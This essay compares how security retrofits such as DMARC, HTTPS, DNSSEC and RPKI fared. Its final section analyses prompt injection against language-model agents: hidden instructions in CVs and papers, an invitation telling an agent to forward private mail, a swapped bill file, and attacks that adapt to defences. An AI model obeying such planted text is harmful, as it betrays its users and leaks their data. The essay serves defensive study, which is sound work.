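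Incentives explain much of this. An owner who moves to `p=reject` risks losing their own legitimate mail, and Herr and Levine warn that finding every source of that mail can take many months. Much of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have received the forgeries. An owner who uses `p=none` risks nothing, because the standard forbids receivers from treating mail differently based on that setting.

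*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) recounts that the IETF published a revised DMARC standard on 20 May 2026, after work that began in earnest around 2019. The revision moved DMARC onto the IETF's formal standards track and lets domain owners set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist. It also dropped a setting that applied a policy to only a percentage of failing messages. Länge and colleagues had advised against that setting because an attacker could get past it by sending more mail, much as repeated tries defeat memory tagging. The new standard still lets domain owners decide whether to enforce anything.

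### What the large mailbox providers' rules changed

A few companies receive so much mail that senders can't ignore their rules. Berezin found that Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 handle incoming mail for 38.6% of the top million domains that accept mail. The next largest named provider handled 1.9%.

Google first used this position in 2022, when it required mail sent to Gmail addresses to carry some form of authentication. By October 2023, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the number of unauthenticated messages reaching its users had fallen by 75%. Google and Yahoo then announced stricter rules for 2024. Anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to either provider must use SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC record. Microsoft followed in May 2025.

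The effect was quick. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. It also relays figures that Google gave to Forbes that October:

- Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%.
- Google counted 265 billion fewer of them in 2024.
- The number of bulk senders following best security practices rose by 50%.

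These are the company's own numbers, and they measure compliance rather than fraud. When a legitimate shop starts signing its newsletter, the count of unauthenticated messages falls, but this doesn't immediately protect anyone from forgery. It helps indirectly, because receivers can be stricter with unauthenticated mail once little of it is legitimate. Chrome's warnings about plain HTTP became practical for the same reason.

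Google has since tightened its enforcement. According to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, messages that break the rules face temporary or permanent rejection from November 2025. But all three companies accept `p=none`, although Microsoft recommends `p=reject`. Berezin concludes that the 2024 rules clearly led domains to publish DMARC records, but that a large part of the internet did only what the rules required.

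The providers could not easily have asked for more, because requiring every domain to publish `p=reject` would break the mail of people who post to mailing lists and contradict the standard's own advice. The providers' power also creates a risk. Berezin warns that an outage or a filtering change at one of the two largest providers now affects a large part of the world's email at once.

Permissions for AI agents could spread in the same way. A large platform might refuse any agent that doesn't declare its permissions. But if the platform accepted every declaration, a builder in a hurry could declare that the agent may do anything, the equivalent of `p=none`. To prevent this, the platform would have to require particular limits and then deal with the useful agents those limits broke.

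### An authorised message can still be a fraud

Even if every domain enforced DMARC, a pass would prove only that the owner of the domain in the From line had authorised its use. Sometimes it proves less, because many owners publish SPF lists that cover large networks. Herr and Levine warn that an overly permissive source on such a list may send mail the owner never intended and still get a pass. The IETF's working group discussed removing SPF from DMARC but could not agree.

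Readers want to know whether a message is honest, which the three checks don't establish. Suppose a fraudster registers examp1e.com, with the numeral 1 in place of the letter l. As the domain's real owner, the fraudster can publish a correct SPF list, sign every message and set the policy to `p=reject`. A request for payment from that domain then passes all three checks. Herr and Levine explicitly exclude lookalike domains from DMARC's scope, along with tricks that use the display name, the free text that many mail programs show beside the address or in place of it. A message from a hijacked account at the real company also passes the checks.

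Email fraud has continued under the new rules. DMARCguard cites an FBI figure of $2.77 billion for 2024 losses to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The total does not show how much of this fraud relied on forged sender addresses and how much used messages that would have passed DMARC.

An AI assistant that reads email has the same gap. Authentication could verify which domain sent a message, but the message could still contain a prompt injection. In David C's example of a CV with a hidden instruction, the candidate might well have sent the CV from a real account under their own name.

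Defenders of email authentication reply that it is meant to give receivers an identity to which they can attach a history, not to detect honesty on its own. When anyone could write example.com in the From line, that domain's good record was of little use, because a forger could borrow it, and complaints about forgeries could harm the real owner. Once a message passes DMARC, Herr and Levine argue, the receiver can treat it as really coming from the domain and judge it by what the domain has sent before. Messages that fail should not count against the domain's owner. The fraudster at examp1e.com has only that domain's reputation, and a new domain has none.

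This reply is good but incomplete, because someone still has to do the hard work of tracking reputations. Large mailbox providers can do that for domains because they see so much mail, but nobody did it for ARC's intermediaries. A patient fraudster can also send harmless mail from a new domain until it looks respectable, or use replay to exploit someone else's good reputation.

Distrust of unknown senders also affects honest newcomers. Berezin remarks that anyone who has set up a new mail server in 2026 knows how hard it is to get its mail accepted at scale, even if they configured every check correctly.

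## What the lasting retrofits had in common

Encryption for the web and email, defences for C and checks on email senders share little technology, but similar things decided how well each of them worked. Six features recur in the three histories:

1. The retrofit removes a class of fault, so another fault of the same kind does not need its own fix.
2. Someone can switch off the fallback.
3. The attacker cannot influence the check. A browser that has stored a rule to use HTTPS meets this condition, while a mail program that reads a STARTTLS offer in plain text does not.
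4. Early adopters benefit even if nobody else joins, or a few gatekeepers can require everyone to join.
5. The property is narrow enough for a program to check. A program can tell whether a signature matches a key, but not whether the sender is honest.
6. Failures are visible to someone who can do something about them.

The table scores seven retrofits. "Yes" means the feature holds in normal use, even if there are exceptions. The scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

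| Retrofit | Removes a class | Fallback can go | Attacker can't influence check | Early benefit or gatekeepers | Narrow property | Visible failures | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARTTLS for email | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Widely used, but similar attacks keep appearing |
| HTTPS with HSTS and browser warnings | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly all public web traffic |
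| TLS 1.3 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many old attacks gone where both sides use it |
| Stack canaries and address randomisation | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Widely used, and attackers get round them at a cost |
| Apple's memory tagging | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Too new to judge, with one public exploit |
| Rust for new Android code | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large fall in memory errors |
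| DMARC | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Many records, much less enforcement |

All seven check a narrow property, so narrowness cannot explain why some did better than others, though it may still be necessary. ARC, which let a mailing list vouch for messages it had altered, left receivers to judge whether the list could be trusted, and it never worked across the whole internet.

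Early benefits and gatekeepers mainly explain how widely a retrofit spread. Compiler and operating system makers can turn on canaries and randomisation for millions of people, whereas each domain owner who enforces DMARC risks losing mail, largely to protect strangers. But a retrofit can spread widely and still provide weak protection, as canaries did.

A retrofit's strength seems to depend on removing a whole class of fault and keeping the security check out of the attacker's reach. The best evidence comes from memory errors, where defences that acted only after the attacker could read or write memory often left another route open. For fallbacks, the best evidence comes from TLS, where the POODLE attack could force a browser and server back to SSL 3.0 even when both supported a better version.

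The evidence that making failures visible helps retrofits is mixed, since seeing a problem does little if fixing it is risky. Hidden failures clearly hurt STARTTLS, but most domain owners who received DMARC reports without enforcing a policy were still not enforcing one eight months later.

### Compatibility wins users and keeps the fallback

STARTTLS kept old mail programs working, and DMARC's `p=none` puts no legitimate mail at risk. Both choices made adoption easy, but they also preserved the old, insecure mode.

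Websites and browser makers dealt with this conflict in two steps. Sites ran HTTPS alongside HTTP for two decades, and browser makers began closing the fallback to HTTP once few people still needed it. Mail servers still use both encrypted and unencrypted connections with each other, because nobody has enough control to end the unencrypted ones.

Financial Cryptography's *H3* (2007) argues against having a first step: "There is only one mode, and it is secure." Its example is the Thunderbird mail program, which encrypted messages only if users turned the feature on. So few did that the designers got little market feedback. The rule is good advice for a new protocol, but a retrofit begins with people already using the insecure mode.

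### What protocol designers concluded

Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared eight sets of case studies in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, a memo for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on internet standards. They found that a new protocol succeeds initially if it meets a real need and early adopters benefit before everyone else joins. It also helps if the people who must do the work are the ones who gain. Security and good technical design had little effect on initial success.

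Thaler and Aboba's clearest example is Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), an early form of Wi-Fi encryption. Its designers used the RC4 cipher badly, but WEP spread because there was no alternative and each network's owner could turn it on independently. This supports only the feature about early benefits. Thaler and Aboba count a protocol as successful if it meets its original goals and is widely deployed, and they note that attackers often take little interest in a protocol's flaws until it becomes popular. A retrofit can therefore pass their test years before anyone seriously attacks it.

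They also identify a seventh feature, room for later changes. Wi-Fi's designers had left enough room in the wider standard for engineers to replace WEP, and engineers used similar room in TLS to introduce TLS 1.3. But this flexibility can also let attackers force a connection back to an older, weaker version, as the POODLE attack did.

When a transition involves many organisations, they cannot all switch on one day, so the old and new versions of a protocol have to run together for a time. In *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, Thaler (2017) warns that this "doubles the attack surface", because an attacker can choose the weaker version or force a downgrade to it. The warning supports removing the fallback to the old version, but it is a general remark, not a finding from his case studies.

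Thaler also warns that the old version may keep spreading during a long overlap. A transition plan should therefore say when removal will start, whether on a fixed date or once use falls below some level. The United States, for example, set a June 2009 deadline for ending analogue television broadcasts. Domain owners, by contrast, can keep `p=none` forever. Thaler does accept indefinite coexistence as a contingency plan, which is sensible for keeping a network running but lets attackers keep exploiting the old version.

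Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, explain why checks on a sender's identity are especially hard to add. As with DKIM, an unsigned message may be forged or honest. Accepting it gives up the main benefit of signatures, and rejecting it cuts off honest people. In a simple version of their model, a receiver starts rejecting unsigned messages when

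B(x) > c + L(x)

Here x is the share of senders who sign, B(x) is the benefit of checking signatures, c is the effort of setting up the checks, and L(x) is the harm from losing honest unsigned messages. A receiver that rejects unsigned messages loses 70% of honest messages if 30% are signed, but only 2% if 98% are signed.

Receivers can start rejecting unsigned messages before all senders sign, if adopters can securely announce that they always do. Receivers then reject unsigned messages from those adopters and keep accepting them from everyone else. HSTS and DMARC's `p=reject` use the same idea, which removes the insecure fallback one adopter at a time.

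Ozment and Schechter also describe Secure Shell (SSH), which encrypts remote logins. Organisations mostly used it to reach their own servers, so they gained nearly the full benefit immediately. Their administrators could also require it. An SSH program usually trusts a server on the first connection and remembers it afterwards. According to Thaler and Aboba, experts criticised this "leap of faith" but users liked it.

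All three works are mainly about adoption. None tested whether removing a class of fault makes protection last, so the evidence that it does comes from TLS and memory errors.

### Two retrofits outside the original three

DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records, including those that tell a computer which address belongs to a name. Without signatures, an attacker who intercepts a lookup can reply with a false address. With DNSSEC, a *resolver*, the server that looks up names for users, checks www.example.com through a chain of keys:

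1. The resolver already has the public key of the root, the top of the directory, and uses it to verify the key for .com.
2. It uses the .com key to verify the key for example.com.
3. It uses the example.com key to verify the signed address.

Each parent domain's records also show whether the domain below it uses DNSSEC, so an attacker cannot make a resolver treat a signed domain as unsigned by deleting its signatures. STARTTLS is vulnerable to this kind of downgrade.

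The other retrofit protects BGP, the routing protocol that Williams-King and colleagues compared with safety training. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to some of YouTube's addresses, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026). The route spread to other countries and cut users there off from YouTube.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks download these records and check the announcements they receive against them, a process called *route origin validation*. An announcement is valid if it agrees with a record and invalid if it conflicts with one. If no record exists, networks normally accept the route, because rejecting it would cut off everyone who has not published one.

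| Feature | DNSSEC | Route origin validation |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a class of fault | Yes, forged records for signed domains | Partly, since it checks where a route starts but not the rest of the path |
| Fallback can be switched off | Partly, for each signed domain | Partly, for each block of addresses with a record |
| Attacker cannot influence the check | Yes | Yes, because networks get the records separately from the announcements |
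| Early benefit or gatekeepers | Little for domain owners, more for resolvers | Yes, a few backbone networks can protect many others |
| Narrow property | Yes | Yes |
| Visible failures | Yes, as an outage for the adopter | Often not |

Based on these scores, one would expect DNSSEC to protect signed domains well, but few domain owners to adopt it. Adoption would go further among resolvers. Origin validation would spread through the largest networks, and attackers would switch to forging paths.

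### DNSSEC grew where gatekeepers could act

Ozment and Schechter expected widespread adoption of DNSSEC among those who would benefit from it, driven by government requirements, subsidised software and useful companion technologies, though they did not say how quickly. But they also reported that Olaf Kolkman, who helped lead the relevant standards group, saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for the registries that run domains such as .com, while full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth those registries needed.

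In 2025, about 36% of users' lookups went through a resolver that checked signatures, but only 7% of domains had a secure chain of keys, according to figures from Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen quoted by CircleID, an internet-industry site. The difference fits the feature about gatekeepers, because an internet provider can turn on checking for all its customers by choosing a different resolver, while signing depends on each domain's operator.

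Signing rates also vary greatly between registries. APNIC Labs, which measures the internet's technical development, cites reports ranging from 0% to 60% of the names under a top-level domain. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (APNIC Blog, 2026) lists Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic among the countries whose registries have automated part of the work. The same automation for .com, which has 159.4 million domains, needs approval from ICANN, which oversees the domain name system. These differences are only limited evidence that automation increases signing, because registries may have automated it where interest in DNSSEC was already high.

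Ozment and Schechter also hoped that websites would use DNSSEC-signed records to tell browsers to connect only over HTTPS. HSTS later let sites send that instruction without DNSSEC, which removed one reason to adopt it.

DNSSEC shows that visible failures can discourage adoption. On 11 October 2026 the operators of the DNS root began signing with a new key, only the second such change in its history. There was no known major outage, but Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported that some older Linux servers that checked signatures could no longer look up signed domains, and email got stuck. Servers that ignored DNSSEC would have avoided these problems.

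The six features also do not cover how well people operate a protection. *Retrofitting Security into Network Protocols* (2014) found that DNSSEC deployments were often incorrect and therefore vulnerable.

### Route validation spread, and attackers forged the path instead

RPKI has done much better. APNIC Blog's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3% of routes for IPv4, the older and still common type of internet address, had a valid record in February 2026. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) puts the figure at 67.4% for late June, and IPinfo puts it at 70% for October, up from 54% a year earlier. The sources may count routes differently, but all show rapid growth.

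Records help only if other networks use them to reject invalid routes, and fewer networks do this than publish records. APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, puts the rate of dropping invalid routes at 26.6% worldwide, 61.3% in North America's registry region and 13.2% in its own. Even so, the network-monitoring company Kentik found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many major networks reject them. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* attributes most of this to the largest backbone providers. A minority of networks can therefore protect many others if it includes those providers.

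Accepting routes without records also made RPKI tolerant of failures. According to slides from APRICOT (2025), a conference for network operators, an outage of several hours caused all of Taiwan's records to expire without disrupting any traffic. Other networks presumably treated the routes as having no record and kept accepting them. With DNSSEC, by contrast, expired signatures can make a domain unreachable. RPKI's tolerance made it safe to adopt, but it also means that protection can disappear without anyone noticing. *Your Router Trusts Its Validator. But Who's Watching the Validator?* (2026) warns that the process that delivers records to a network's routers "often breaks silently".

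Attackers also changed their methods, as expected. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes two networks that in June announced 13 address blocks belonging to Chinese carriers. From 19 July, they instead named the real carrier as the origin and inserted a false link in the path. One snapshot showed 1,294 China Mobile blocks affected. Origin validation could not detect this because the origin was correct. The timing does not prove that validation caused the switch, but the second method would have worked against any network that relied on origin validation.

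ASPA, a newer addition to RPKI, lets a network publish a signed list of its providers so that other networks can spot a false link. In early 2026, about 0.5% of networks had published one, according to APNIC Blog's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026).

Chan, Dash and colleagues had tried to forecast this contest much earlier. In *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (2006), they simulated networks that adopt a protection only when its immediate benefit exceeds its cost. Almost all networks adopted the protection below a certain cost, and almost none did above it. The researchers concluded that benefits for early adopters are not necessary for wide adoption, and not sufficient either, since the cost may still be too high. This qualifies Thaler and Aboba's advice.

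Under the simulation's more realistic attacker model, protecting the whole path was up to ten times as adoptable as checking the origin alone. Operators nevertheless chose origin checks. The simulation is compatible with that choice if origin checks were easy enough to deploy, and publishing a record is much simpler than having every network sign each announcement. This suggests that operators can choose a narrow protection that is easy to deploy even if a stronger one would offer them more.

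The gaps in routing also weaken TLS. Certificate authorities commonly confirm that an applicant controls a domain by connecting to it, and a hijacker can divert that connection. Doug Madory's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, published by Kentik, describes an attacker who hijacked addresses belonging to the software company Softaculous, used the hijack to obtain a fraudulent TLS certificate, and then sent a malicious update to some of the company's customers.

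### How much the cases can prove

DNSSEC and RPKI fit the six features fairly well, but this is not a true prediction, because anyone scoring them today knows how they turned out. That knowledge makes it easy to give a struggling retrofit a "partly" where a successful one would get a "yes". In a stricter test, several people would score a retrofit before its results were known.

Whether a retrofit looks like a success also depends on when it is judged. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter counted fewer than 300,000 website certificates, compared with 40 million names under .com alone, and judged that HTTPS had not passed its tipping point. Thaler and Aboba suggest allowing an average protocol five to ten years before calling it a failure. HTTPS was already about that old by then, and most of its growth came later. DNSSEC could also recover, particularly if ICANN approves automation for .com.

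There are also too few cases to separate features that tend to occur together. Google controls a popular browser, so it could require HTTPS, restrict the fallback to HTTP and show people a warning. It also controls Android's code, so it could choose Rust and have the compiler reject errors. Three or four of the features may be effects of one company having enough control. If so, copying them without that control might achieve little.

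The largest gap in this evidence is the retrofits that hardly anyone remembers. IPsec, which encrypts internet traffic at a lower level than TLS, is remembered but found only limited use. According to slides from USENIX (2003), a computer security conference, Windows, Solaris and Cisco equipment already included it, but people used it only for private connections into company networks. Many other proposals never got that far. A draft from the IRTF, the internet's research task force, collects lessons from one family of networking ideas, most of which nobody deployed. Some forgotten security retrofits may have had all six features and still failed, for reasons we can't learn from the surviving cases.

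## Can a model be made to separate instructions from data?

SQL injection was one of the most damaging faults on the web, and websites now rarely have it. The fix is a retrofit that removes the whole class of fault by keeping an attacker's text from ever becoming a command. Prompt injection looks like the same fault in a language model, so the fix for SQL injection is a natural place to look for a solution.

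### How a database keeps commands and data apart

SQL is the language in which programs give commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname. A careless programmer builds the command by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
```

If someone types Smith, the database receives `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'` and returns Smith's orders. If someone types O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the quotation early. The database takes `O` as the surname and tries to read the rest as SQL, so the query fails. An attacker exploits the same mistake by typing an apostrophe followed by valid SQL, which the database then runs.

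In a *parameterised query*, the program sends the command and the surname separately:

```
Command:  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?
Value:    O'Brien
```

The database parses the command while the question mark still stands in for the surname. It then compares the seven characters of O'Brien with the surnames in its table. An apostrophe in the value cannot change the command, because the database never parses the value as SQL. This holds for every input, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

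The fix spread slowly. David C of the NCSC dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and the peak of the attacks to around 2010. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of the 2010s. A decade of breaches led to better defaults. Programmers can still build queries insecurely by joining strings, but each site that stopped doing so protected its own database without waiting for anyone else.

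### Why a prompt has no such boundary

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) says that programmers solved SQL injection by no longer treating users' input as privileged instructions, and proposes that OpenAI's models learn to do the same. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is available for models.

Rescorla objects that a database processes commands and values differently, while a language model processes everything in one way. The model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Instructions and data are both earlier tokens that influence the prediction. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins and ends, but the model has learned only from examples how to respond to them, and Rescorla notes that they do not prevent confusion. He therefore calls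 models "inherently confusable".

The lack of an architectural separation between instructions and data is a strong argument against any guarantee that a model will tell them apart, but we can't infer from it how often a model will confuse them. Nothing in the architecture separates questions from statements either, and models learn that difference well. They might learn to tell instructions from data nearly as reliably. But an attacker can search for inputs the model still gets wrong, so a low error rate on ordinary text is not enough.

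### Training a model to rank its instructions

The *instruction hierarchy* ranks text by its source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then anything that arrives through a tool, such as a web page. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks. If a web page contains an instruction to email the conversation to a stranger, the chatbot should ignore it and continue its task.

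Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of artificial examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, put the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as it would answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The training improved resistance to extraction of the developer's instructions by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks, which they had deliberately left out of the training, by more than 30%. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests.

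OpenAI's later version of this training, described in *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), is much more demanding. GPT-5-Mini had to follow simple rules that a short program could check, such as keeping a PIN secret or always including the word "kiwi". Throughout the training, a second model attacked GPT-5-Mini and revised its attempts based on which ones worked. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so GPT-5-Mini could not score well by refusing everything.

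| Test | Attacks resisted before training | Attacks resisted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's fixed set of prompt injections against agents | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |

The perfect score is limited evidence of security, because the attacks in a fixed set cannot adapt to the defence. Guo and colleagues therefore also paid 127 people to attack the model and refine their attempts. Those who succeeded at a given task shared a bounty, usually $510. They succeeded in 11.7% of their tasks, compared with 36.2% before the training. The rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked the answers. A single attempt succeeded about 0.4% of the time, roughly an attacker's chance against an 8-bit memory tag, but people made an average of 52 attempts per task.

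Guo and colleagues also trained a model to attack a frozen copy of the improved GPT-5-Mini. Its success rate started low but kept climbing as training went on, though the checking model slowed the climb. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning, citing a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks beat a combination of the instruction hierarchy and another trained defence every time. The new training clearly makes attacks harder, but it has not produced anything like the reliability of the database, which treats a value as data whatever it contains.

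Part of the difficulty is deciding what the model should learn. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) reports that the ranking sometimes inverts, so that a model gives text from tools more authority than it should. This may be because, in training, a search result or a calculation tends to be more accurate than the user or the model's own memory, so the model learns to rely on tools. It then has to rely on a web page for a basketball score while ignoring instructions on the same page.

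A model should obey some tool results. In an example from *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a developer tells the model to follow the decisions of an authenticated permission checker. A document that claims to contain such a decision has no authority, even though it reaches the model by a similar route. A programmer who writes a parameterised query decides in advance which input is only data, but a model has to judge from context which sources have authority, and may have to do so for many at once. Current models learn fewer than five fixed ranks of authority, and *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) says it is unclear whether they could handle more.

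Some researchers have tried to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. One technique marks the source of each token by adding a signal to the token's numerical representation, which an attacker cannot forge by typing text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that this mainly changed how readily a model refused, not how accurately it resolved conflicts between instructions. Even if the signal is reliable, the model still has to learn how to use it.

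### Planning before reading untrusted text

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in 2025. It is designed on the assumption that a model will sometimes obey the wrong text, so ordinary software around the model keeps instructions and data apart. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two models. One plans and can request tool calls but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

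Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. If Alice makes this request, CaMeL would handle it roughly as follows:

1. The planning model sees only Alice's request and writes a short program:

```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
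summary  = reader("Format this schedule", schedule)
email.send(to="john.doe@company.com", body=summary)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the calendar entries and labels them with where they came from and who may read them. The planning model never sees the entries.
3. The reading model formats the entries. Suppose a stranger has sent Alice an invitation containing an instruction to forward her private mail. The reading model may be fooled, but it has no tools, so it can only change the text of `summary`. That text keeps the labels of the data it came from.
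4. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies the policy for the email tool. The address came from Alice's request, so the stranger did not choose it. If John may also read the calendar entries, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter blocks it.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the policies as Python functions that the interpreter runs whenever the program calls a tool. The program works much like the command in a parameterised query. Its structure is set before any untrusted text arrives, so the stranger can supply a value but cannot add a line to the program. The stranger can still change what the email says, so John might read that a meeting has moved when it has not.

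Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs of this kind. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The designs achieve this to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an injected instruction can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
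| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading outside data | Change the details of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | The planning model passes outside text around without seeing it | Change that text |
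| Code then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the first step, such as a database search, but not the reply directly |

All six make the agent less general. A customer-service chatbot that only has to find an order or point to the password page loses little. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because the model can no longer use the results to decide whether to run another query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and advise developers to build narrower ones.

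### What the separation costs

Most measurements of the downside use AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks in which researchers plant malicious instructions. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. They tested it with its policy checks on and off. Turning the checks off leaves only the division between the two models. The table omits the attacked runs that did not finish.

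| CaMeL's policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| On | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |

Planning first provided most of the protection, because in about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that the plan would never include. The policy checks stopped the one remaining attack, but they also prevented nearly half of the tasks that CaMeL completed without them. The figures are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks, but Garby and colleagues cite a similar result from another team. That team's system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL with policies completed 7.

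Some tasks fail because the user wants outside text to determine an action. If Alice asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from the file, and a strict policy will block the payment. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, whose planning model can *endorse* such data by deciding, before it reads the file, that the file may be trusted for this purpose. With its checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

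In both failures, the agent was meant to pay a bill from a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent paid it. Labels could not distinguish the real bill from the false one because both came from the file the user had told the agent to follow. Three other systems had trouble with this case or a similar one. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the "semantic limit" of defences that track where data came from.

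Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparison exaggerates how much such defences reduce an agent's usefulness. They acknowledge that the defences have reduced task completion by up to 30%. But the unprotected agents in those comparisons act freely, whereas a cautious product asks its user before every action that matters. A fairer comparison would measure how much each agent can safely do without anyone's approval. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model, a basic agent that had to ask before such actions finished 24.3% of tasks without needing approval. FIDES, a Microsoft system similar to CaMeL, finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, a version that takes the policies into account when planning, finished 59.1%.

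Separating instructions from data can also help an agent complete its task. On simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, injected text diverted the basic agent in 15–61% of tests, depending on the model and site. It never diverted Prudentia, which completed at least as many tasks because the distracting text never reached it. But these tests were easy cases for Prudentia, because posting a comment or voting for a post does not require an agent to act on what strangers have written.

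For harder tasks, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Kolluri and colleagues prefer fewer requests partly because people who see too many start approving them without reading. But the user has to judge the whole email, including anything an attacker has inserted.

Papers on newer designs report smaller losses. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a separate program checks the exact details of each action, and the model receives reference numbers and short summaries in place of sensitive documents. With the older GPT-4o-mini, this system cut successful AgentDojo attacks from 31.5% to 0.6%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent read untrusted text in a confined side branch, so that the text does not restrict everything the agent does afterwards. It reports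 64–91% of the available utility and no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. Both teams tested their own systems under policies they chose, so outside developers may not do as well.

Those developers can now try FIDES, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The system labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and the labels follow the content through tool calls. Someone still has to write the rules, and *SPA* (2026) warns that when each tool has its own detailed policy, the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete.

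The software that tracks the labels must also be correct. Garby and colleagues found errors in CaMeL's tracking rules and wrote their own system so that a computer could check the proofs of its security. For the same reason, Schell wanted his security kernel to be small enough to verify.

### Harm that needs no tool

Rescorla calls defences like CaMeL "at best a partial solution". They can stop an agent from sending private email to a stranger, but not hidden instructions in a paper from biasing a model's review of it. He cites a researcher who in 2025 found hidden instructions in 18 papers on a preprint site, some of them meant to make any AI that read the paper review it positively. A review has to depend on the paper, so no policy can forbid the paper from influencing it, and there is no tool call to block.

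The recruiter in David C's example has the same problem. Under the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each CV, so a hidden instruction in one cannot lower another candidate's score. But it can still raise the dishonest candidate's own score, which is all that candidate wants. If the recruiter then invites them to an interview, the injection has had a real effect even though the model only produced text.

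Parameterised queries do not stop a database from storing a false surname either. But a false surname affects only the answers that use it, while a sentence in a CV can change how the model judges everything else in the document. Only a change to the model itself, or a person who reads the CV, can deal with that.

### Is the NCSC too pessimistic?

David C is pessimistic about models themselves, but he recommends CaMeL and the six designs as ways to limit what a confused model can do. Kolluri and colleagues go further, saying that such defences provably eliminate prompt injection if the labels and policies are correct. Their claim is reasonable for actions that the policies cover, where the separation comes close to eliminating the whole class of vulnerability. It does not extend to reviews and summaries, so it does not refute his main argument.

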